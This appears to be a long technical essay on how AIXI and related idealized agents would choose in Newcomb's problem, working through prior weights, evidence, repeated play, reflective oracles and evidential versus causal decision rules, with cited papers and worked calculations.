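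AIXI is close to this unlimited chooser, because its formula uses the results of calculations that no machine could complete. As a claim about agents that could exist, Lewis and Richardson's objection therefore counts against AIXI as well. As a claim about the formula, it does not. The formula has a definite value whether or not anything could calculate it, and the predictor in this case is an ordinary computer, so the contest is unequal by definition. (An equally powerful predictor would need something like a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that use the same device.)

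A computable predictor has less computing power than AIXI, so it fails in the defiance game. In Newcomb's problem, it still cannot copy AIXI's calculation, but it could forecast two-boxing by a shorter method, such as a proof.

### When the chooser is AIXItl

AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, reverses the advantage. Take unrealistically small limits on its programs, such as a length of l = 20 bits and a running time of t = 1,000 steps per cycle. AIXItl then needs about a billion steps to make each choice, and there are three cases:

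- A predictor that needs fewer than 1,000 steps, and is short enough, can be one of AIXItl's hypotheses. AIXItl can then simulate it.
- A predictor that can run for well over a billion steps can simulate AIXItl and wait for its choice.
- Between these limits, neither can simulate the other in full.

In no case can both finish, which is what Lewis and Richardson expected of real opponents.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a point related to the first case in a mailing-list discussion with Shane Legg. He argued that AIXItl would learn the rule by which someone rewards it for judging mathematical statements, perfectly so if that person's reasoning fell within the limits t and l. Otherwise, he expected AIXItl to do at least as well as any human within those limits. By the same reasoning, AIXItl could learn a small enough predictor's method after seeing enough of its forecasts.

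In the second case, the usual account of Newcomb's problem applies again, so the predictor needs no proof or estimate of λ. It would also win the defiance game, because AIXItl's policy is computable and the forecaster in Leike and Hutter's proof can therefore be built for it. AIXItl would do as predicted in every cycle and never earn anything.

The limit on time also affects what AIXItl can infer from the data it sees. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string, presses one of two buttons, and then sees the 256-bit string from which a standard scrambling function produced the first. One button always pays a dollar, whatever the strings are. The function is easy to run forward, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it, and trying every possible 256-bit string could take 2^256 attempts.

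A predictor could use the same kind of function to publish its forecast in scrambled form before AIXItl chooses. It would add random digits to the forecast before scrambling it, then reveal the digits once the boxes were open so that anyone could check that the forecast had not changed. With any realistic values of t and l, AIXItl could not unscramble the forecast in time. AIXI, which has no time limit, could read it as soon as it was published.

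## What evidence could teach AIXI about the predictor

AIXI takes one box if action-linked programs have more than a thousandth of the total weight, so evidence about the predictor matters only if it changes their share. That share grows only if AIXI observes something that action-linked programs predicted better than the other programs did.

### When the link is imperfect

The threshold of a thousandth is the small prize divided by the large one. It assumes that the contents of the box always match the choice in an action-linked program. But environment programs can be random, so AIXI also considers programs in which the contents match only with probability p. Suppose these programs have a share λ of the weight and fixed-contents programs have the rest. One-boxing is then worth this much more than two-boxing:

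λ × (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

AIXI therefore takes one box when λ is greater than 0.001/(2p − 1). (This formula and the bit counts below come from applying AIXI's definition to the payoffs, not from the forum debate or a published theorem.) If p is 1, the threshold is 0.001, as before. If p is 0.9, it rises only to 0.00125. If p is 0.5005, Lewis's figure, the threshold is 1, so all of the weight would have to be on the action-linked programs.

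### Counting bits

Suppose AIXI plays the game many times, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both, and the contents match its choice in every round. A program that links the contents to AIXI's action predicts this, but suppose it is 100 bits longer than a program that treats each round's contents as a coin toss. Its starting weight is then 2^(−100) times that of the shorter program.

The rival gives each result a probability of one half, so every round halves its weight, as if its program were one bit longer. After n rounds, the action-linked program has 2^(n − 100) times the rival's weight. If the next round were the last, AIXI would take one box only if this ratio were above 1/999. The ratio is 1/1,024 after 90 rounds, so AIXI would still take both boxes, but it rises to 1/512 after 91 rounds, which is enough for AIXI to take one.

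An imperfect link gains weight more slowly. If p is 0.9, a correct forecast multiplies the program's weight relative to the rival by 1.8, and a wrong one divides it by 5. When forecasts are right with probability p, the average gain per round, in bits, is:

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Accuracy of the link (p) | Share of the weight needed | Rounds needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 91 |
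| 99% | 0.00102 | 98 |
| 90% | 0.00125 | about 170 |
| 75% | 0.002 | about 480 |
| 60% | 0.005 | about 3,200 |
| 51% | 0.05 | about 330,000 |

These figures assume a poor rival. A better rival contains the predictor's method and uses it to calculate each forecast from what AIXI has done so far. If the forecasts are always right, this program returns the same percepts as the action-linked program in every round. The two differ only in the percepts they would have returned if AIXI had chosen differently, which AIXI never observes. If the action-linked program is 100 bits longer than this rival, its weight is still 2^(−100) times the rival's after a million rounds.

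AIXI can use the predictor's mistakes to tell the two programs apart. A program that calculates the forecasts also predicts which of them will be wrong, while a program with a 99% link predicts only that about one in a hundred will be. The action-linked program's log-likelihood therefore falls behind by about 0.08 bits per round, or 81 bits over 1,000 rounds. As AIXI gets better at modeling an imperfect predictor, it gives less weight to the link.

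However, the predictor's method may be long. Suppose it adds 10,000 bits to a program, while the link adds only 100. The action-linked program starts with far more weight than the program with the full method. If the forecasts are always right, it keeps that advantage and AIXI takes one box. If one forecast in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 123,000 rounds for the link's weight to fall below the threshold. The case for two-boxing therefore assumes that AIXI has already learned how the predictor works or has some other reason to include the predictor's method.

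### Watching other players

The advocate of two-boxing thought that AIXI could learn this from watching the predictor's 1,000 games with other people, but one opponent doubted that AIXI could learn much about its own game from them. He said that seeing a program correctly predict other simple programs, whose source code he could read and run, would not come close to convincing him that it could predict his decisions. He added that he is more like those programs than AIXI is like any player the predictor can predict. On this view, AIXI could learn that the predictor is good at forecasting people and still have no idea how it would forecast AIXI.

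He also thought a hundred bits of evidence would be easy to get. Thermal and quantum noise affect how a die lands after bouncing a couple of dozen times, so a single throw gives AIXI about 2.58 bits that it could not have predicted. With a webcam, AIXI might collect hundreds of bits in a fraction of a second. But new information is not necessarily evidence for the link. If both programs give each face of the die the same probability, the throw doesn't change the ratio of their weights.

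Watching other players has the same limitation. Those players are part of the environment, so a program has to compute their choices. One program might make the box's contents always match the player's later choice, reading AIXI's action as input on AIXI's turn. Another might predict each choice from the player's appearance and past behavior. If the predictor is right 1,000 times out of 1,000, both programs fit the observations, and AIXI's choice depends on their lengths.

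A single mistake by the predictor could change AIXI's choice. The advocate of two-boxing allowed that the predictor might be right only 999 times in a thousand. Suppose the two programs are equally long, and the second one explains the mistake, perhaps as the result of the player changing her mind in an unusual way. The first program only gives each game a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, so it gives the observed results a probability of about 2^(−11.4), or 0.0004. Its share of the weight falls from a half to about 0.0004, and AIXI switches from one box to two.

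Someone could also tell AIXI the rules. One participant imagined training AIXI to understand English and then describing the problem to it. AIXI would then give more weight to programs that predict a reward for each combination of a description and an action. These programs could in principle lead it to follow almost any decision theory, depending on its history and its universal machine. The advocate of two-boxing replied that this would test how AIXI answers questions about Newcomb's problem, not what it would do when facing the boxes.

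AIXI can still learn from what people tell it about boxes in front of it. If their past statements about the results of its actions have been true, it will give more weight to programs that make their next statement true. When people explain Newcomb's problem, they usually say that the predictor is almost always right. That fits both programs in which the boxes' contents are fixed before AIXI acts and programs in which the contents depend on its action. But they also say that the money is already either in place or not, which fits programs with fixed contents better.

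### Playing repeatedly

AIXI may well learn to one-box if it plays the game often enough, as several participants thought, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the original problem.

Suppose the predictor always forecasts that AIXI will repeat its last choice. In each round, the opaque box is already full or empty, so AIXI's choice affects only what will be in the box next round. Taking one box costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round. This is worthwhile if AIXI's discount factor, the value now of a dollar received one round later, is greater than 0.001. A causal decision theorist would reason the same way. In the last round, either agent would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

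AIXI therefore one-boxes in this game even if action-linked programs have no weight. This is why the advocate of two-boxing did not count repeated games as Newcomb's problem. Another participant suggested a few practice rounds with play money. The objection was that the player might not prefer a million play dollars to a thousand, as Newcomb's problem assumes. The participant responded that people compete hard even when nothing is at stake, and that success with play money now can stand in for real money later.

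Repeated play could show AIXI whether the predictor is only copying its last choice. After a series of one-boxing rounds, AIXI could take both boxes. It would get $1,001,000 if the predictor copies, and $1,000 if the contents are linked to its present choice. Either way, the experiment would cost AIXI nearly a million dollars, in the next round if the predictor copies and in the same round if it doesn't, so AIXI has little reason to try it before the last round.

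If AIXI starts by taking both boxes, it may instead get stuck doing that. Suppose it has taken both in every round and always found the opaque box empty. This history fits a program in which the box is always empty, but it also fits an action-linked program, in which the contents depend on AIXI's choice. AIXI could test them by taking only the opaque box, which costs it $1,000 if the box is always empty. If the box turns out to be full, AIXI can collect a million dollars in every remaining round.

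With N rounds left, no discounting and only these two hypotheses, the test is worthwhile if the action-linked program's share of the weight is greater than 1/(999 × N + 1). This threshold is the familiar one in a thousand for a single round, and about one in a million with 1,000 rounds left. If the link adds 20 bits to the program, AIXI would test it with at least 1,050 rounds left. If the link adds 100 bits, AIXI would need more than 10^27 rounds. The advocate of two-boxing conceded that AIXI should eventually try one-boxing in a long series, but thought that it might take a very long time. Whether he was right depends on how many bits the link adds.

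Even a successful test would not prove that the link is real. If the predictor foresaw the test, it would have filled the box. Finding the million dollars would then rule out the program in which the box is always empty, but not a program that calculates the predictor's forecasts.

One participant described a repeated game in which AIXI would vary its choices without needing to experiment. AIXI lives in a house and sometimes wants the money, but at other times does not, because it fears burglars or a money-laundering charge. The contents of the box match its choice every time, so the action-linked program would gain weight relative to the coin-toss program, as in the example above.

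The advocate of two-boxing answered that a player who does not want the million is not facing Newcomb's problem. He also thought the link would be longer than it looked. The games might take place in cycles 5, 67, 166, 190 and 222, so the program would need a routine that recognizes each game and reads the right action. But the routine adds to the program's length only once, while the coin-toss rival loses another bit in each round. A rival that could work out when AIXI fears burglars, and forecast its choice from that, would lose no bits.

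### When the starting weights decide

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that can stop AIXI from ever testing a hypothesis. The prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always take both boxes".

The construction adds one environment to AIXI's usual hypotheses and gives it nearly all the weight. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the usual mixture of hypotheses. If AIXI deviates, it gets no reward from then on. Following the policy therefore gives AIXI no evidence against the added environment, which keeps its weight.

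The policy remains AIXI's best choice as long as its expected reward under the usual hypotheses exceeds a small number ε, chosen in advance. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem always pays at least $1,000, or about 0.000999 if the largest possible payoff counts as 1, so an ε of 0.0005 is small enough. With these weights, AIXI takes both boxes even if one-boxing would certainly pay a million dollars under the usual hypotheses.

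The same construction works for the policy "always take one box". A predictor that knows AIXI's weights fills the box every time, so AIXI keeps earning a million dollars and has no reason to find out what two-boxing would pay. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that for an AIXI with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one for some universal machine. Another universal machine makes every policy equally good. It scrambles AIXI's actions in every possible way and gives each way the same weight, so AIXI expects the same reward whatever it does during its lifetime. In Newcomb's problem, this AIXI's choice would depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

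One could object that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define exactly. One suggestion is that a natural machine and an ordinary one should each be able to run the other's programs with only a few extra bits. The machine that scrambles actions fails this test if AIXI's lifetime is long, because every program on it needs an extra bit for each cycle.

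The dogmatic machine does better. With an ε of 0.0005, it needs about 11 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The extra bits an ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs include a description of the policy, but "always take both boxes" is short. In any case, the test only compares a machine with another that somebody has already accepted as ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid this dependence in 2010 by looking for a stable average over all machines, based on how easily each one can simulate the others, but no such average exists.

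A link that takes ten bits to encode is enough to change AIXI's choice in a single game. Without an agreed natural machine, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the link must take more than ten bits. If it took 1,000 bits on one ordinary machine, that would be much stronger evidence, since another machine could reverse the result only by encoding this particular link in very few bits.

An agent could rely less on its starting weights if it sometimes explored to learn. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible over time, whichever universal machine it uses. Exploring can be dangerous or lose a lot of reward. In Newcomb's problem it would cost at most $1,000 a round if the contents are fixed, but what the agent learned would depend on how the predictor dealt with exploration.

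### Rewards that depend on the policy

A participant in the forum debate claimed that even a toy reinforcement learner, a simple program that learns from rewards, would learn to one-box. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) seems to support him. Basic learners faced a version of Newcomb's problem and learned to take the action with the highest expected utility.

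But the result depends on what the predictor forecasts. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study predictors that know how likely the agent is to take each action but not which one it will take this time. They call such a setting a Newcomblike decision process. What happens next depends on the current state and the agent's action, as in an ordinary decision process, but it can also depend directly on the agent's policy, including the probabilities of actions it does not take.

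Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small prizes, with 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the predictor fills the box with probability q. The average rewards are then:

One-boxing: 10 × q

Two-boxing: 10 × q + 5

The policy as a whole: 5 + 5 × q

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 a round. But for any probability q of one-boxing, the agent does better in the rounds where it takes both. Suppose a learner starts by one-boxing 90% of the time. It finds that one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing 14, so it takes both boxes more often. By the time it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but two-boxing still looks better, so the learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 a round.

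Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about agents that estimate the value of each action, eventually choose the action with the highest estimate almost all the time, and have accurate estimates in the limit. Such an agent can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, one where every action the agent takes is the best one available given that it has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Several standard learning methods meet the theorem's conditions if the agent never completely stops exploring.

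Continued exploration therefore leads these learners away from the best policy. An agent that nearly always takes both boxes will nearly always find the opaque box empty when it tries taking only that box. If the agent explores only finitely many times, it may never learn that two-boxing earns more, and the theorem then allows it to settle on one-boxing.

In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveler's policy, waits in the city where he expects to find her. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores at random. It never mixes its choices evenly, so it can't converge on a policy. Newcomb's problem has the same structure if someone offers AIXI a large enough prize for proving the predictor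 wrong.

Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary decision process if the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. In that case the box is usually full even when the agent one-boxes just to experiment, so a simple learner that tries both choices learns to one-box. The participant's claim is right for this kind of predictor but wrong for one that knows only the probabilities of the agent's actions.

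AIXI does not choose at random, so a predictor that knows its policy also knows what it will do, including when it will experiment. AIXI still behaves differently from a simple learner facing the first kind of predictor, which takes one box because that has paid more in the past. AIXI can also explain the same payments with a program that calculates the forecasts, and in that program two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more in each round.

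Some learners avoid the trap by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learner that judges policies by their worst-case results also finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

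### If AIXI treated its own actions as evidence

One could instead keep AIXI's method of learning and change its hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that generate its actions as well as its percepts. These programs can include a common cause of the choice and the forecast. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made that action likely, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory. Joint AIXI resembles the variant that a participant in the forum debate had suggested.

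However, joint AIXI can be worse at learning from experience. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward. This is like a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect link, except that the prizes are 1 and 0. This environment is one of ordinary AIXI's hypotheses, and no sequence of actions can produce evidence against it. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its action, even though every previous reward matched.

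The problem arises because joint AIXI assigns some probability to programs that stop producing output. If it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, it can learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this also works for environments that involve chance, such as one with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, but the question is open.

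Wyeth and Hutter's negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody knows whether it would produce one of the troublesome sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a good design. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a different agent that can include itself among its hypotheses.

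## Giving the predictor and the agent equal powers

AIXI has an advantage over an ordinary predictor because it can use the results of the predictor's program, while the predictor cannot run AIXI. A theorist can remove this advantage by giving the predictor an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. But if the oracle is too strong, the predictor gains an advantage over AIXI.

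### Stronger oracles for the predictor

Suppose the predictor has a halting oracle, so it can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop. It can then calculate the weights F, E and L to any precision. By increasing the precision, it will eventually find out whether 999 × L is greater or less than F + E, and so whether AIXI will take one box or both. If there is an exact tie, it will keep calculating forever. A second-level oracle, which solves the halting problem for machines that have a halting oracle, would handle ties too, because Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's exact choice is in the class Δ₃.

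This predictor makes no mistakes for AIXI to foresee, and AIXI cannot simulate it, because AIXI's hypotheses are ordinary programs. This removes the main reasons for doubting that AIXI faces the standard problem, so the dispute between one-boxing and two-boxing returns. In a single game, AIXI's choice still depends on whether action-linked programs have more than a thousandth of the weight.

Repeated games are different. When the predictor was an ordinary program, the best alternative to the action-linked program contained the predictor's method and used it to calculate each forecast. No environment program can contain a halting oracle, so AIXI now has no such alternative. If AIXI's choices vary in a way that no short program reproduces, action-linked programs predict the contents better than any other programs, and AIXI learns to take one box. But if it takes both boxes every time, action-linked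 programs still have no predictive advantage.

One could strengthen AIXI in turn by letting its environment programs use a halting oracle. But a predictor with the same oracle could not then compute AIXI's choices in general. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with a halting oracle. The side with the higher-level oracle would have the advantage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this infinite hierarchy of oracles with a reflective oracle, a single device that can answer questions about machines that use it.

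### How a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a machine M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if M's probability of returning 1 is greater than p, and no if it is less. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The random answers prevent the contradiction that rules out a program for the halting problem. A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself is more than 50% likely to return 1, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine has exactly a 50% chance of returning 1, and in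 that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

When a machine might never return an output, the oracle may treat the probability of that happening as if it belonged to either output, so its answers need not reveal whether the machine halts. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

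The proof describes a search that an ordinary computer could carry out. At stage k, the computer considers tables of approximate answers to the first k questions, each rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and rejects any table that already contradicts their behavior. It then tries to extend a surviving table to the next question. If no extension works, it goes back to an earlier table. The answers eventually settle, but as with AIXI's choices, the computer cannot determine when they have.

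### A predictor that consults the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define an agent that follows causal decision theory. The agent cannot simply simulate its surroundings, because they may contain another agent that is simulating it. Instead, it asks the oracle one question. Let u(both) and u(one) be the expected utilities of two-boxing and one-boxing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a test machine that returns 1 with this probability:

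(u(both) − u(one) + 1) / 2

The machine returns 1 with probability greater than one half exactly when two-boxing is better. The agent asks whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes both boxes if the answer is yes.

Fallenstein and colleagues discuss games in general, but their definition also covers a predictor that uses the oracle. Suppose the predictor queries the oracle about whether the agent's program is more than 50% likely to take one box, and fills the opaque box if the answer is yes. To evaluate an action, the causal agent's model replaces the output of the agent's decision process and leaves everything else unchanged. The query is still about the agent's original program, so the forecast is the same for both actions, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

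If payoffs are scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, the test machine returns 1 with a probability of about 0.5005, which is above one half, so the oracle must answer yes every time. The agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor learns this from its own oracle query and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. Neither side needs to simulate the other, and the forecast is certain to be right. The result is the same as the one causal decision theory gives in the ordinary problem.

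The agent would do better if its model replaced the forecast along with the action. One-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the test machine would return 1 with a probability of about 0.001. The agent would take one box, the predictor would foresee it, and the agent would get the million. Fallenstein and colleagues require only that the model give the true outcome for the action the agent actually takes. Both models meet this requirement, so using the oracle does not settle whether the box's contents should be treated as fixed or as linked to the action.

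Equal powers make a real difference if someone offers the agent a prize for proving the predictor wrong. With a prize of $2,000, a computable predictor would always be wrong about AIXI. With a reflective oracle, no definite forecast can be right, so both sides must randomize. Let y be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The expected payoffs are:

One-boxing: y × 1,000,000 + (1 − y) × 2,000

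Two-boxing: y × 1,003,000 + (1 − y) × 1,000

These are equal when y is one quarter, and each is then worth $251,500. The answer to the predictor's question is random only if the agent takes one box exactly half the time, so the forecast is right in half of all games. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that causal agents with a common reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

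### Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth

AIXI can use the same device. In 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute credited Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor with showing that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider hypotheses about itself and its copies without contradiction. In this version, called reflective AIXI, the programs that model the environment can query the oracle. The agent's choices can also be computed with the oracle, so another reflective AIXI can be part of its environment.

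Game theorists had been looking for a set of strategies with this property since the 1990s. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and gives some probability, or "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Such a set is hard to find because the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside the set.

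The 2016 paper gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using a set of strategies that each cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to the set, the best reply can fall outside it. Ordinary AIXI has the same problem with a larger set, since its hypotheses cover computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable.

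The paper uses a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the optimal replies to beliefs about the set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also consider players who do not know what game they are in and who use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true. They prove that in any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is within any given margin of the best reply approaches 1.

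Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a second player who earns a reward for each correct forecast. In a single game, the only Nash equilibrium is for the agent to take both boxes and for the predictor to expect it. But a theorem that only guarantees play within a margin of the best reply could also permit one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box and the agent takes only that box, the agent falls short of its best reply by $1,000, or 0.000999 of the largest payoff, which a margin of 0.01 would allow.

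One-boxing can even be an exact equilibrium in a long series of games, because the agent has an incentive to protect its future income. Convergence to equilibrium therefore does not determine what the agent will do.

Wyeth and colleagues also note that the environment a player faces depends only on the game and the other players' strategies, not on the player's own. For reflective AIXI, a predictor that queries the oracle is therefore part of a fixed-contents program. Such a program can now compute every forecast, including those about AIXI, so AIXI regains the rival hypothesis it lacked when the predictor had a halting oracle. AIXI's hypotheses still include action-linked programs, and its choice still depends on their share of the weight.

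With a reflective oracle, a fixed-contents program can forecast AIXI by asking the oracle about AIXI's formula. This may also weaken the argument that an action-linked program could be shorter when the predictor runs copies of the players, since that argument relies on the fixed-contents program needing a special case for AIXI. However, the fixed-contents program must still include the text of the formula, and nobody has worked out which of the two programs would be shorter.

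### Choosing in a world that contains the agent

A reflective oracle lets the agent calculate more, but Savage's rule, which AIXI follows, still needs a source outside the rule for the probabilities of percepts given each action. Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential decision theory to an agent that makes a series of choices in a world that also contains facts about the agent. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, π the agent's whole plan, s the hidden state and e the next percept. The three rules they define use these probabilities:

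Action-evidential: P(e | h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, π) = Σₛ P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π)

Causal: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent also counts what it would do later, including in situations that may never arise. There is only one causal version, because a causal agent learns from its past choices but does not treat its present or future ones as evidence.

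Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and gave them variants of Newcomb's problem and of the kitten case. In one variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing. In the extended kitten case, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears.

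| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes both |
| Contract available | Does not sign, takes one box | Does not sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Looking allowed | Does not look, takes one box | Does not look, takes one box | Does not mind looking, takes both |
| Kitten with doctor | Sees the doctor, does not pet | Skips the doctor, does not pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

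The causal agent signs the contract only if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. After signing, it would get $1,000 less by taking both boxes than by taking one, so it takes one and ends up with $700,000 after paying for the contract. The evidential agents get the full $1,000,000 without signing. They avoid looking into the box because they know they would take both boxes if they saw what was inside.

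The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it knows that it would not pet a kitten and treats this as evidence that it has no parasite, even though it may never meet a kitten. An agent that also draws evidence from its later actions can therefore do worse than one that considers only its next action.

The action the causal rule selects depends on which facts the modeler puts into the hidden state, and this weakness bears directly on AIXI. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the modeler treats the box's contents as a hidden state, the causal agent takes both boxes. But the modeler could instead treat the contents as a chance event after the action, with a 90% chance of a full box after one-boxing and a 10% chance after two-boxing. Everitt and colleagues show that the causal and action-evidential rules agree whenever a model has only one possible hidden state, so the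 causal agent now takes one box.

These two models assign the same probabilities to everything the agent can observe. In AIXI's terms, one corresponds to a mixture of fixed-contents programs and the other to a random action-linked program. Everitt and colleagues say there is yet no general principle for choosing which uncertainty a modeler should put in the hidden state. AIXI has no modeler, so its starting weights determine this instead.

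They also argue that neither theory fully treats the agent as part of its world. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with the same source code, the opponent defects exactly when the agent does. This connection is logical rather than causal, and their causal diagrams leave it out.

### When neither side knows more

Equal computing power does not guarantee equal knowledge, and Hoang shows that Newcomb's problem is very sensitive to a difference in knowledge. In his version, described earlier, the predictor fills the box with the probability it gives to one-boxing. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will take one box, and σ² the variance of what it expects the predictor's estimate to be. If the two start from the same beliefs and the predictor has all the agent's data and perhaps more, then:

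Probability of a full box given one-boxing = p + σ²/p

Probability of a full box given two-boxing = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference is σ²/(p(1 − p)). One-boxing is better when this difference is at least the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. The condition is met when σ is about 0.016, for example if the agent believes the predictor's estimate will be either 48.4% or 51.6%, with equal probability. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is then 50.05%, which is Lewis's threshold. One-boxing is therefore better even if the predictor knows only very slightly more than the agent.

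If the predictor knows as much as the agent, σ² is zero and even an evidential reasoner should take both boxes. But Hoang's formula requires p to lie strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that is certain what it will do cannot use the formula to evaluate doing something else, because the conditional probability is undefined. A reflective oracle can give both the predictor and the agent this certainty. The causal agent above is certain to take both boxes, and anyone with the oracle can find this out.

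Hoang's other result concerns rewards that depend on the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. AIXI's framework does not allow such rewards. Reflective AIXI's framework partly does, because an environment program can query the oracle for the probability that the agent's program takes one box, and set the reward accordingly. But when the agent compares actions, it does not change the program named in the query, so it still treats the oracle's answer as a fixed fact about the world.

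### Agents that predict their own choices

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines a reflective oracle with action-evidential choice. Its agent, self-reflective AIXI, has hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, including its own future actions. It takes the action after which it expects the most reward, and predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will carry out a plan. It resembles joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter had shown may fail to learn a simple link between its actions and its rewards. Joint AIXI's actions are too hard for its hypotheses to compute. Self-reflective AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses can use the oracle, so the standard theorems about Bayesian learning apply to its predictions about the course of events it actually experiences.

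Wyeth designed self-reflective AIXI partly for worlds that can interfere with it. In one of his examples, radiation in some rooms of a damaged nuclear plant makes a robot act differently than it intended. Ordinary AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, but self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions there go wrong.

The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. In another example, it wants to reach a second island and could easily swim there, but it is not sure that it would swim once in the water. If it thinks it might let itself sink, it may never jump in to find out. Wyeth tried to limit this problem with a theorem that, in a deterministic environment, an agent does almost as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will go on choosing by the same rule. He later added a note that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate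 the value of actions it does not take. He thinks a specially chosen oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Wyeth does not discuss Newcomb's problem, and he says he has not studied games against copies of the agent. The same gap about untaken actions appears when his rule is applied to the two boxes. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take both and that the predictor has foreseen this. It never gives any finite history a probability of zero, so it can still ask what to expect if it takes one box. The answer depends on the few remaining programs in which it does so:

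- In some of them, the agent's way of choosing leads to one-boxing, the predictor foresees this, and the box is full.
- In others, its way of choosing leads to two-boxing, but a fault like the one in the irradiated robot changes the action, and the box is empty.

One-boxing is then better if programs with a full box have more than about a thousandth of the total weight of programs in which the agent one-boxes. An agent that treats any departure from its expected choice as almost certainly a fault will behave like a causal reasoner and take both boxes. An agent that allows even a small chance that it has misjudged how it chooses will one-box. Wyeth's definitions do not settle which kind of agent self-reflective AIXI would be, so the earlier question about action-linked programs becomes one about the agent's beliefs about itself.

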